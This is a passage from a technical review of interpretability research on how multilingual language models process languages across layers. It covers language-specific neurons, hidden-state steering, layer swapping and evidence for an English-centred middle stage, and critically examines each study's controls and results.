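| Random | 32.7 | 25.2 | 21.2 | 15.1 | 40.8 |
| The language's own | 34.9 | 28.5 | 23.4 | 16.9 | 44.6 |

The English column shows the average score of the four separately trained models, none of which saw any English during this training. English gained 3.5 points, more than any language the models were trained on. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that different neurons handle different languages. The opposite conclusion is more natural, because if the Swahili neurons served only Swahili, training them should not have changed the English score.

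General-purpose neurons would explain the result better, and the deactivation tests had already suggested that PLND selects many of them. The random neurons can't rule this out because they are as weak a control here as in those tests. Training the Thai neurons on Swahili text would be a better control. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from choosing influential neurons rather than from matching them to the language.

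Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, got a very different result with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. They trained the models on 100,000 English examples from XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested them in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. The method was LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it. To confine the correction to chosen neurons, they used

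W′ = W + M ⊗ (BA),

where A and B are two thin matrices, ⊗ multiplies entry by entry, and M is 1 for the chosen neurons and 0 elsewhere. They trained the attention layers as well. These are the accuracies for Llama, with neurons selected by LAPE, the method of Tang and colleagues:

| Feed-forward neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| English | 80.2 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
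| Language of the test | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Both | 80.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 |
| Random | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.8 |

The choice of neurons made no difference. Mondal and colleagues suggest that neurons have several functions, so adjusting them cannot change one language in isolation. A more direct explanation is that the training examples were in English. The training signal for a neuron's row in the final feed-forward matrix is proportional to the neuron's activation. LAPE selects Vietnamese neurons partly because they are seldom active in other languages, so training on English could hardly have changed their rows.

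A second detection method gave the same null result. It ranks neurons by how often they exceed the 90th percentile of their own values in a language. Under the paper's definition, however, every neuron does so about 10 per cent of the time, so it is unclear from the formula how the researchers ranked them.

### Whether the neuron results conflict

The two studies differ in their models, detection methods, training data and tasks, so a direct comparison can't identify the cause. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues, 2025) helps because it used LAPE and included both of the models that Mondal and colleagues had tested. But Gurgurov and colleagues trained the neurons on up to 100 million tokens of text in the target language and kept the attention layers frozen. Across the 12 languages, the number of these neurons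 in Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 1,150 for Georgian to 6,020 for Welsh.

On average, this improved translation and understanding in the target languages more than training random neurons or the whole model did. Llama's score on general English benchmarks barely changed, from 63.1 to 63.0. The choice of models and the use of LAPE therefore can't explain why Mondal and colleagues found no improvement. Their training on English examples probably can, although their learning rate on XNLI was also a hundred times lower, which made each update much smaller.

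The results are compatible if training these neurons can teach a model more of the language they are associated with but does not transfer skills from English. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports a similar pattern without any training. Amplifying a language's neurons sometimes improved performance in that language but generally reduced it in others.

None of this is strong evidence for stages, because the three training studies used neurons from many depths at once. In the study by Gurgurov and colleagues, most of the selected neurons were in the upper layers, while the random ones were spread evenly through the network. Training the selected neurons may therefore have worked better because they were nearer the output, where it may be easier to improve the prediction of Welsh or Georgian words. A comparison with random neurons from the same layers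 would show how much selecting neurons by language helps.

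## Steering hidden states at inference time

Steering changes hidden states rather than weights, so researchers can choose the layer, the token and the direction separately. If the middle layers work in or near English, pushing a Swahili question towards English there should help the model answer it. If those layers treat all languages alike, the push should make little difference. The same push near the end of the network should change the language of the reply. In earlier experiments, researchers improved answers in other languages by copying in states from English prompts, steering Gemma 2 2B towards English, or favouring the experts that English mathematics uses.

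### From parallel sentences to a direction

The methods start from texts with the same meaning in two or more languages. Researchers run them through the model and save the hidden states at a given layer, often only for the last token. The simplest approach is to compute a steering vector from the average difference,

v = average of [h(English) − h(other language)],

and add it to new states with strength α.

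The alternative is a linear map, a matrix W that turns each state into its English counterpart as closely as possible. Least squares finds the W that minimises

sum of ‖W h(other language) − h(English)‖².

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one mostly for meaning and one for language. Two Portuguese sentences have the states (1, 2) and (3, 2), and their English translations have (2, 0) and (6, 0). The average difference from Portuguese to English is (2, −2). Adding this vector to the Portuguese states gives (3, 0) and (5, 0), which match the English states in the language number but only roughly in the meaning number, because the vector moves every state by the same amount. A matrix can move each state differently, and one that doubles the first number and sets the second to zero gives the English states exactly.

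Researchers then try several strengths, and often several layers and tokens, on a set of validation questions and keep the settings that work best.

### Mapping other languages towards English

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, call their method INCLINE. They learned a map for each language and layer from 500 sentence pairs. At the last token of a prompt, in every layer, they computed

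h′ = h + αWh,

choosing α between −1 and 1 for each language and task. This adds the estimated English state to the original rather than replacing it. In the example above, α = 1 turns (1, 2) into (3, 2), which points more nearly in the English direction. With α = −0.25 the result is (0.5, 2), which points further away from it.

Most of the tests used BLOOMZ 7.1B, but the MGSM test used a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematics. The last column shows the results of translating the questions into English with Google Translate instead.

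| Benchmark | Unsteered | INCLINE | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (causes and effects) | 61.6 | 65.2 | 73.3 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 75.0 | 79.9 | 76.6 |
| XWinograd (ambiguous references) | 57.1 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| X-CSQA (commonsense) | 47.4 | 48.5 | 58.5 |
| XNLI (inference) | 46.5 | 48.1 | 50.7 |
| MZsRE (factual questions) | 40.0 | 43.2 | 73.6 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 39.4 | 42.9 | 46.7 |
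| FLORES (translation, BLEU) | 46.1 | 48.2 | – |
| WMT23 (translation, BLEU) | 13.8 | 14.2 | – |

The method takes little time. Learning the maps for Swahili took 172 seconds, and steering increased the time per question from 0.71 to 0.80 seconds. But translating the questions into English helped more than steering on five of the seven tests where the researchers tried it, and the difference was very large on factual questions, so the maps don't give the model the equivalent of an English question.

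Some of the improvement may have little to do with language. On XStoryCloze, a model chooses between two endings, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Llama 2 7B scored 0.9 per cent in Swahili before steering and 17.7 per cent after. It must usually have failed to give a usable answer, and steering apparently made it follow the required format a little more often.

A BLOOMZ hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so infinitely many linear maps can fit 500 sentence pairs perfectly, and a perfect fit is little indication of how well a map will work on a new sentence. Fitting the maps to 500 professionally translated pairs from the FLORES development set instead raised the average FLORES score to 50.9. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to translation quality, but these sentences also resemble the test sentences more closely than the original training pairs did.

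The layer study fits poorly with a simple staged account. On factual questions in Portuguese, steering every layer raised the score from 45.5 to 52.1 per cent, while steering any single layer left it below 50. Later layers generally worked better than earlier ones, and changing the hidden states or feed-forward outputs in some middle layers sharply lowered accuracy. If English helped most in the middle layers, steering should have worked best there. The states in those layers may already be in a shared format, so that an imperfect map mainly adds errors. That explanation would preserve the idea of a shared middle stage, but not the idea that this stage needs more English. The study covers only one language and one task.

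On XStoryCloze, the best steering strength was positive for Spanish but negative for Chinese, meaning that for Chinese, moving away from the estimated English state worked better than moving towards it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the sign depends on how closely a language is related to English, but a shared English-like workspace should help distant languages at least as much as close ones.

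They also tried French as the destination. Scores for translation into a language other than English rose by an average of 5.35 BLEU points, so the method doesn't depend on English. Comparing French maps with English maps on the same reasoning questions would have been more useful.

### Into English and back again

The most literal use of the staged account comes from Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs and LVLMs via Representation Engineering*. They push states towards English to improve the reasoning, then push them back a few layers later so that the reply comes out in the right language. The two vectors, shown here for Thai, are

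v₁ = average of [h(English solution) − h(Thai solution)]

v₂ = h("answer in Thai", written in Thai) − h("answer in English"),

where each h is the state of the last token. The model's own solutions to 100 problems supply the first vector. After adding either vector, the researchers rescale the state to its original length. They repeat both steps for every token that the model generates.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the first vector worked best near layer 20 and the second near layer 23. These are the results on MGSM, with accuracy averaged over seven languages:

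| Vectors added | Accuracy | Language fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 84.7 |
| First only | 71.3 | 26.2 |
| Both | 70.0 | 92.7 |

With only the first vector, the model mostly wrote in English, which alone could have improved its reasoning. Adding the second vector brought the replies back to the right language and kept about 70 per cent of the gain, and nearly all of it in Thai. Raising the second vector's strength from 0 to 0.75 increased the share of replies in Thai from 7.9 to 99.2 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 75.2 to 74.8. At full strength, accuracy fell to 72.1 with no real increase in Thai replies. This is good evidence that late layers can change the output language while keeping most of the gain from an earlier intervention.

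The result is weaker evidence that the model reasons in English between the two interventions, because only three layers separate them and most of the network has already processed the token by layer 20. As with the steering vectors of Lim and colleagues, the gain may also come from the English solutions being better rather than from English itself. Li and colleagues don't report results for the second vector alone, so it's unclear whether that would have helped too.

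The method raised accuracy by an average of 5.48 points across four benchmarks and six models, three of which also accept images. The MGSM results call for some caution because the 100 problems came from MGSM itself, which has only 250 test problems and a handful of worked examples. Accuracy also improved on MSVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, where this concern is weaker.

In a further experiment, the researchers reversed the first vector and applied it while the model was still processing the question, on the theory that early states lean too far towards English. This raised Qwen 2.5 7B's average MGSM score across eight languages from 67.9 to 70.9, compared with 71.0 for the two-step method. But in a related vision-language model, the reversed vector lowered the average on another benchmark by nearly 4 points. The researchers attribute the drop to that model's English-heavy training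 on images, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result and did not test it.

### Removing the language

Another approach is to take the language out of the hidden state. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, were inspired by evidence that people's language areas stay largely inactive during reasoning. (The lead author is Weixiang Zhao, not the Yiran Zhao of MWork.) They averaged each language's hidden states and found the few directions along which those averages differ. If P is the matrix that keeps only the part of a state along those directions, then

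h′ = h − λPh.

In the two-dimensional example, λ = 1 would turn (1, 2) into (1, 0). The researchers removed the language part in the middle layers and restored it in higher layers. Average MGSM scores rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points in all ten models they tested. Strengthening the language part instead made three models less accurate.

Removing the language-specific part of the hidden states in Qwen 2.5 7B moved the states for French, Japanese, Thai, Swahili and even Chinese towards the English ones. When that part was not restored, the model increasingly replied in English. Removing a language and steering towards English may therefore be much the same intervention. These results are consistent with a shared space that lies near English, but also with an output stage that defaults to English when no signal specifies the language.

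Steering barely moved the English hidden states in the plots for Qwen 2.5 7B, yet that model's English score on XWinograd rose from 73 to 78 per cent. Across the ten models, English gained an average of 2.3 points on this test. These gains are puzzling because English should have gained little if steering helps by freeing the reasoning from an unhelpful language.

Removal worked from the early to the middle layers, and the exact choice of layer mattered little. In the upper layers, it made the models stop answering in the language of the question. This supports a separate output stage but provides little evidence about the input stage, because the method changes the hidden state only at the last token of the prompt. The model can still get information about the language from all the other tokens.

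In Qwen 2.5 3B, removal raised the average MGSM score from 55.8 to 59.0, close to the 60.3 from reinforcement learning and far above the 49.1 from supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning figure is doubtful because all 11 scores behind it are multiples of 10, as they would be if the model had been tested on only ten problems per language.

### Steering towards the target language

Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, report gains from adding language-specific information to hidden states, which seems at odds with the gains reported from removing it. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, nearly all zero, and reconstructs the state from that list. For each language, they find the three features whose average activity differs most from the average over the other languages. They convert these differences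 into a vector and add it to the hidden state of the prompt's last token after the final layer.

In Gemma 3 12B, this raised average accuracy from 54.5 to 65.8 per cent on XCOPA, from 45.6 to 49.8 on XNLI, and from 54.8 to 62.6 on PAWS-X, a test of whether two sentences mean the same. These are among the largest gains from any steering method here, but they probably don't come from better multilingual processing. On XCOPA and PAWS-X, the model only chooses between the letters A and B. If u is the direction that favours A over B in the output head, the choice depends on whether this sum is positive:

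(h + αv) · u = h · u + αv · u.

The last term is the same for every question in a given language. (The final normalisation rescales the state but can't change the sign.) Steering after the last layer can therefore shift the model towards A or B, but it cannot improve the model's comprehension of a particular question or its reasoning about it. A model that picks one letter too often would be expected to score only a little above chance without steering, and correcting that bias would raise its scores.

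The results on mathematics, where the model has to write out an answer, support the same conclusion. The average MGSM score over four languages rose only from 80.5 to 81.1. Later tokens do not attend to the last layer's output for the prompt, so the vector could directly change only the first token of the answer.

Wang and Koehn also applied a least-squares map towards English at the same layer and token. This map did better than their own method on XCOPA and PAWS-X, where it scored 67.5, but hardly helped on XNLI. Pushing towards English and pushing towards the target language therefore both improved two of the three tests when applied at the same place. Increasing the length of the hidden state vector alone made almost no difference, and selecting individual numbers in the state instead of autoencoder features helped much less.

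The layer sweep on XCOPA doesn't identify a particular stage either. Steering after layer 6 raised validation accuracy by 13.9 points, and steering after layer 47, the last, raised it by 13.4. Steering at an early layer could in principle affect how the model processes the question, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

### Making English examples more like the question

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, studied prompts with six solved examples in English followed by a question in another language. They computed a vector from English to the question's language, averaging over all tokens, and added it to the hidden states at one layer. Adding it to the English examples worked best on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, with the best settings for each language, accuracy rose from 61.0 to 65.9 per cent on MGSM, from 61.4 to 64.3 on XNLI and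 from 65.8 to 68.6 on MSVAMP. Having the model translate the examples first scored about the same on MGSM (66.1) but needed hundreds of extra tokens per question.

This study has the most useful controls. The researchers replaced each language's vector on MGSM with that of another language or with a random vector of the same length, and tuned the settings again in the same way:

| Vector added | MGSM accuracy |
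|---|---|
| None | 61.0 |
| Most distant language | 62.1 |
| Random | 62.4 |
| Nearest language | 63.6 |
| The question's own language | 65.9 |

The right language accounts for most of the gain, but a random vector still achieved 1.4 of the 4.9 points. On XNLI, where the random vectors had a fixed length of 1, they achieved 2.0 of the 2.9 points. The gains from random vectors probably come from selecting among up to 96 combinations of layer, strength and position for each language. Some combinations will look good on validation questions by chance, and a few of those will also do well on the test. The test sets are also small, with 84 MGSM problems per language.

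The best layers were usually 5 for mathematics and 10 for XNLI, out of 32. Making the examples look more like Swahili should not have helped if the input stage had fully converted both languages into a shared format, so the gain suggests that the conversion is incomplete, at least at that depth. However, mismatched languages can't be the whole explanation, because adding the vector only to the question, which was already in the target language, raised the MGSM average to 63.9.

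### One map for many languages

Sun and Moens (2026), in *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion*, merge the maps that INCLINE keeps separate. They subtract the identity matrix I, which leaves a state unchanged, from each language's map W(s). They then discard the maps furthest from the average and average the rest:

ΔW = average of [W(s) − I] over the languages kept

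h′ = h + αΔW h.

The same map is then used for every language, so the input language doesn't need to be identified. The merged map scored an average of 51.8 across eight benchmarks and four model families, compared with 50.2 for INCLINE and 48.9 without steering. In this rerun, INCLINE scored slightly below the unsteered models on XStoryCloze and another commonsense test, so its original gains don't always carry over.

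A merged map could hardly beat separate ones if each language needed a very different correction, so much of what the maps do must be common to many languages. This fits a shared middle stage. But averaging also reduces the noise in maps learned from a few hundred sentences, and Sun and Moens apply their map with a different formula from INCLINE's, so sharing may not explain all of the improvement. All the merged maps steer toward English, so the result can't show whether English is a better target than Spanish or Chinese.

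### Whether opposite directions support the same stages

Some of the contradictions between these results are only apparent. INCLINE usually moves the hidden states of a Swahili question toward English, while language vectors move the hidden states of English examples toward the Swahili question. Both methods bring the two languages closer together, which could help if the input stage had left them too far apart. Neither result requires the middle stage to operate in English.

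Other successful interventions move the languages further apart, including the negative strength for Chinese, the reversed vector in Qwen 2.5 7B and the vectors that Kirtane and Huang added only to the question. A staged account can accommodate these results by assuming that a model needs more information about the language early on and less later. But if a gain from pushing in either direction counts as support, the gains alone don't test the account. The test has to depend on which layers are best to steer, and these differ between sweeps.

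| Method | Random direction | Destination other than English | Best or most useful layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCLINE | Not reported | French, for translation | All together; some middle layers do harm |
| Two-step steering | Not reported | Not reported | 20, then 23, of 28 |
| Language removal | Not reported | Not applicable | Early to middle |
| Autoencoder features | Not reported | The question's own language | 6 and 47, about equally |
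| Language vectors | Yes | The question's own language and others | Usually 5 or 10 of 32 |
| Merged maps | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The results agree more about the upper layers than about the earlier ones. Removing language information in the upper layers changed the language of the reply, and restoring it at layer 23 corrected the language while keeping most of the accuracy gained at layer 20. No comparable result isolates an input stage or shows that the middle stage has to be in English.

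The lack of random controls matters most for the smaller gains. INCLINE improved XNLI by 1.6 points, less than the 2.0 points that Kirtane and Huang's random vectors achieved on that test in Llama 3.1 8B. Language removal improved MGSM by less than the random vectors' 1.4 points in four of its ten models. A gain of a point or two is therefore too small to show what the middle layers do unless it is compared with a random vector tuned in the same way. The smaller gains may still be real, because these comparisons are across different models and Kirtane and Huang searched more settings than INCLINE did, which would have helped their random vectors.

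## How separable the stages are

If a model's stages are separable, their boundaries should fall at about the same layers regardless of the language, the task or the method used to locate them. The table gives boundaries from several studies as percentages of model depth, so 50% is halfway through the layers.

| Study | Model | Languages and task | Method | Input stage ends | Output stage begins |
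|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | Chinese, reading | Deactivation | 25% | 94% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Chinese, reading | Deactivation | 19% | 91% |
| Bandarkar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Four languages, mathematics | Layer swap | 16% | 94% |
| Lasbordes and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | French, German, Spanish, Swahili, reasoning | Layer swap | 36% | 64% |
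| Lasbordes and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Chinese, reasoning | Layer swap | 36% | 58% |
| Bafna and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23 8B | 36 languages, single words | Logit lens | – | 88% |
| Wendler and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Chinese, single words | Logit lens | 50% | 88% |
| *LinguaMap* | Qwen3 32B | Several languages, prompts | Logit lens and similarity | – | 86% |
| Qian and Scherrer | Gemma 3 4B | Translation | Patching | 50% | 71% |
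| Qian and Scherrer | Llama 3.1 8B | Translation | Patching | 44% | 75% |
| Qian and Scherrer | Qwen 3.5 9B | Translation | Patching | 59% | 88% |

The rows do not all measure the same event. Zhao and colleagues tuned their boundaries on one Chinese test and used them for every language and task. Lasbordes and colleagues' figures are the edges of the block they copied. Copying earlier layers did little harm, so 36 per cent is a poor estimate of where an input stage ends. Qian and Scherrer's first figure is the depth at which content becomes available at the last token of the prompt, and their second is the depth at which closely related output languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, begin to separate.

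Even so, the stage boundaries vary widely. The input stage ends between 16 and 59 per cent of the way through the model, and the output stage begins between 58 and 94 per cent, so no depth belongs to the middle stage in every row of the table. Differences between models explain only part of this variation, since in Llama 3.1 8B alone the output stage begins around layer 24, 28 or 30, depending on the method.

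Where the stages divide depends about as much on the language as on the method. In Gemma 3 4B, a patch could switch the output to English 47 per cent of the way through the layers, long before related languages separated. When Bandarkar and colleagues swapped layers, the best settings for Telugu, in which Llama was weak, generally took more layers from the language specialist than the best settings for Japanese, though the differences in score were small.

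The task seems to have the least effect on where the boundary between stages falls. Qian and Scherrer took reading questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language but usually not in another, and copied the last token's state from the successful run into the run in the other language. Copying at layer 16 gave 22 per cent correct answers, and copying at layer 17 gave 71 per cent. Copying a state from an unrelated question never did much better than guessing. Content also became available at layer 17 in translation. Such a sharp change at the same layer in two tasks is the best evidence for a stable boundary, although Llama's switch to English was more gradual.

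### Removing one stage and sparing the rest

Deactivation experiments also give mixed results. Deactivating early language-specific neurons can leave performance in English intact. With its late French experts deactivated, Qwen3 solved French problems in the wrong language but just as accurately. It mostly kept to Swahili when its late Swahili experts were deactivated, but got far more problems wrong. The output stage is therefore easier to separate from the reasoning in French than in Swahili.

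Language and reasoning may be easier to separate by direction in the hidden states than by layer. Weixiang Zhao and colleagues improved reasoning by removing a few language-related directions, and the choice of early or middle layer made little difference. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) reports a similar tolerance to layer choice when steering Gemma 2 9B, a 42-layer model, with sparse features for reasoning concepts that languages share. Steering improved results on MGSM across a broad range of the layers tested (4, 12, 20, 34 and 38), and layer 20 worked best overall. If reasoning took place only in the middle stage, steering at layers 4 and 38 should have worked poorly. A model could instead handle both language and reasoning in most layers, in different directions and in changing proportions.

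### The same depths in English alone

Some of the multilingual pattern may have little to do with translation. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used a million tokens from the Pile, a mostly English collection of text, and proposed four stages:

- The early layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest here.
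- The next layers build up features of the text's meaning but make little progress towards predicting the next token.
- From about halfway, the model turns these features into predictions. Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, and the logit lens moves quickly towards the final answer.
- The last layers remove or weaken candidates. Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them.

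Lad and colleagues call the boundaries fuzzy and say that several stages can operate at once.

This is close to the neutral version of the staged account, which involves no translation. If the outer layers deal with tokens and the middle ones with meaning, languages will differ most in the outer layers because they use different tokens. The same reasoning explains why English texts on different subjects showed the opposite pattern in mixture-of-experts routing, differing most in the middle layers, since they share most of their common words but not their meaning. The rise of the Chinese word "花" in the late layers of the logit lens is also less remarkable if English words become likely in the late layers when the text is English.

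General depth structure does not explain why "flower" becomes likely before "花", though, or why researchers can change the language of a reply without changing the answer. It also does not guarantee that representations of different languages will converge in the middle layers. A useful control would compare English sentences with English paraphrases that share few words. If their hidden states converged and separated as those of translations do, convergence in the middle layers would be weak evidence about multilingual processing in particular.

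### Why exchanged layers prove less than they seem to

Lad and colleagues also deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy. Deleting or swapping the first layer severely damaged performance, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia, but either change to the middle layers did little harm. Swapping layers did less harm than deleting one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports even smaller effects, finding that deleting any layer except the first barely affected text prediction.

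The way layers add to the hidden state helps explain this. Let A(h) and B(h) be the updates that two neighbouring layers compute from a state h. In the normal order, the result is

h + A(h) + B(h + A(h)),

and in the reverse order it is

h + B(h) + A(h + B(h)).

If the updates A(h) and B(h) are both small compared with h, then B(h + A(h)) is close to B(h), and A(h + B(h)) is close to A(h). Applying the updates in either order then gives roughly h + A(h) + B(h).

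The same reasoning applies to swapping in a layer from another specialist. A model can often tolerate losing a middle layer. Replacing that layer with its counterpart from a model fine-tuned from the same parent should usually do less damage, because the two models compute similar updates. Near-linear fine-tuning updates make a swap easier still. If a model still works after a swap, that is therefore weak evidence that its layers do separate jobs.

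The comparison is limited because Lad and colleagues changed one layer or one neighbouring pair at a time, inside a single model, while layer swapping replaces several layers at once. They also scored one token at a time. If each token independently had a 95 per cent chance of staying the same after a change, a 100-token reply would come out unchanged only 0.6 per cent of the time. Many of the changed replies would still be correct, but good next-token predictions don't guarantee that a long calculation will still be correct.

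Tolerance also cannot explain why some swaps improve a model and others fail in particular places. When Lasbordes and colleagues swapped layers, only English middle layers improved the French specialist, and copying beyond layer 22 made it stop reasoning in French. That failure is much better evidence of a boundary than the many swaps that worked.

### Every token passes through every stage

Every token goes through all the layers, although a diagram of the staged account can suggest that a question enters at the bottom of the network and an answer leaves at the top. In the tennis-ball problem, this includes each word of the Swahili question, the last token of the prompt and each token of the reply. Through attention, layer 20 can use what the model has computed for earlier tokens up to layer 19, but layer 5 of a later token cannot use anything computed at layer 20 for an earlier one. Results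 from later layers can reach the early layers only when the model generates a token and takes it as new input.

"Translate, then solve" need not happen in one pass. The model could work out the meaning of the Swahili word for "balls" when it reads that word, multiply 2 by 3 at a later token, write "6", and add the 5 several tokens after that. The stages would still occur in order for each token, but different parts of the problem would be at different stages.

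This may explain some of the spread in the table. Deactivating early neurons affects the words of the question directly and puts the end of the input stage at about a fifth or a quarter of the depth. Patching the last token detects the content of those words only after attention has carried it there, which may be about halfway through the model. Both results could be right. If so, the sharp step in Gemma shows when the content reached the last token, and the input stage could have ended several layers earlier.

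Lad and colleagues warn that their stages are averages and that particular kinds of token may differ from the average. In a multilingual model, a Swahili noun split into six tokens and the numeral 5 could need very different amounts of early processing. Averaging over them could make several sharp transitions look like one gradual curve.

Attention also provides routes around the middle stage. At the last token, a late layer can read late states of the question's words, which still carry information about their language. The most important translation heads in Llama are in the middle layers, as the account predicts, but this does not rule out other routes. Many function words, such as "du" in French, also appear in the output without an English equivalent in the logit lens. Qian and Scherrer patched only the last token, and they note that their negative results therefore cannot exclude signals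 at other tokens. Path patching with the middle layers held fixed at every token would be a better test. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Wendler and colleagues ran this test, so the requirement that no needed computation bypasses the middle stage remains largely untested.

### English in the layers and English in the text

A model can pivot through English in its layers without writing any English. For example, the French specialist with English-trained middle layers still wrote its reasoning in French.

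Liu and colleagues measured how much models can solve without writing everything out. They tested reasoning models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters in 11 languages and made each model reason in the language of the question. They then cut the reasoning off at different points and asked for an answer. Their score is the area under

a(r) × (1 − g(r)), for r from 0 to 1,

where r is the share of the reasoning left visible, a(r) is the share of problems solved, and g(r) is the share of those solved problems whose answer already appears in the visible text. If a model always solved half of the problems, and the answer was already visible in a fifth of those cases, it would score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

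On MGSM, the largest model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in French and 0.30 in Swahili. On competition mathematics, it scored 0.06 in English and 0.00 in Swahili. Models can apparently solve many easy problems without written working but depend on it for hard ones.

The score overstates what the layers do alone. If the visible text ends with "there are 6 new balls", the model has only one addition left, but a correct answer still counts as latent reasoning. In a cleaner test with all the written reasoning removed, the model still solved about a fifth of the MGSM problems at the first attempt in languages such as English, French and Chinese. Liu and colleagues found partial evidence that some of these answers may have been memorised.

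Training can make a model's pivot language appear in its written reasoning. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems translated into five languages, rewarding correct answers regardless of the language used for reasoning. Some models drifted into English, which the paper calls cross-lingual collapse. The table gives accuracy and the share of words in the intended language before and after training.

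| Model | Language | Accuracy | Words in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ukrainian | 53.8 → 70.9 | 82.9 → 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Thai | 58.3 → 74.6 | 94.2 → 84.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8 → 39.7 | 98.8 → 99.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Thai | 36.6 → 68.3 | 87.2 → 8.3 |

According to the paper, models drifted into English because they occasionally tried reasoning in it, succeeded more often, and received more reward for it. Harder problems strengthened the drift. When the researchers added them to Qwen's Korean training, the share of Korean words on the school mathematics test fell from 94.0 to 14.5 per cent. Giving Llama an extra reward for staying in Ukrainian prevented the switch but reduced the gain in accuracy.

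Switching to English was not always necessary for a gain, however. Llama improved almost as much in Thai, where it still wrote mostly in Thai, as in Ukrainian, where it switched to English.

The drift into English is consistent with two explanations. The middle layers may already have worked in English, in which case writing in English spared the model from converting each written token out of English and back. Or the model may simply have learned to reason better in English than in Ukrainian. Both explanations predict the same change in the text, so the drift does not show that the middle layers worked in English.

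Agents, models that plan steps and call tools, can make the pivot even more explicit. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave agents the same tasks in up to 41 languages and compared the sequences of tools they chose. On tasks adapted from public benchmarks, the agents called the translation tool more than any other. The researchers then took the tool away from four models or told them to use it first on tasks in languages other than English.

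Removing the tool seemed to make the agents' actions more similar across languages in all four models, but it also shortened the action sequences, and short sequences match more easily. The researchers corrected for length in two ways. With either correction, removing the tool reduced similarity in Gemma 3 27B. For Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick, the two corrections gave average effects with opposite signs, so the support for a causal effect is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Requiring translation helped most consistently in the models that had used it least. The researchers had predicted the results for two of the four models.

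Asking the agents to avoid English did not work. When told to reason in the language of the task, Gemma used a non-Latin script in only 0.79 per cent of its reasoning on tasks written in such scripts, and Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages, did so in 0.08 per cent. This shows a strong tendency to write in English, though the English tool names and labels in the prompt may have encouraged it.

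Mukherjee and colleagues link the agents' habit of calling translation tools to earlier findings of English in the middle layers, but their experiment does not test those layers. The tools never ran, so agents that requested a translation did not receive one. The experiment mainly measured the similarity of actions rather than accuracy. An agent might even call a translation tool because its layers do not convert the question well enough.

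### What gradual stages can still predict

The best reply to these objections is that researchers can use the stages to decide where to intervene even if the stages overlap. In Qwen3 8B, training in different languages changed the weights in similar directions from layer 13 to layer 22, and layer 22 was also the last layer that Lasbordes and colleagues could copy without making the French model lose its language. Because one measurement came from the weights and the other from the model's behaviour, their agreement is better evidence than either alone. The block of layers they chose using French also worked in three other languages and needed only a small change for Chinese.

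A gradual account of the stages can make testable predictions: changes to the middle layers should affect an answer's content more than its language, changes to layers near the end should do the reverse, and the balance should shift steadily in between. This account does not need a single boundary for all models, or for each layer to have only one function.

The practical value of the staged account depends on how much it shortens the search for the best layers. Researchers usually try several layers and keep the best, which doesn't require assuming stages. A stricter test would be to choose layers in a new model using only the similarity of its weight changes, and to record the choice before measuring accuracy. If the chosen layers regularly performed nearly as well as the best block from a full search, and other blocks of the same size did not, the account would be useful for prediction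 even if the stages had no sharp boundaries.
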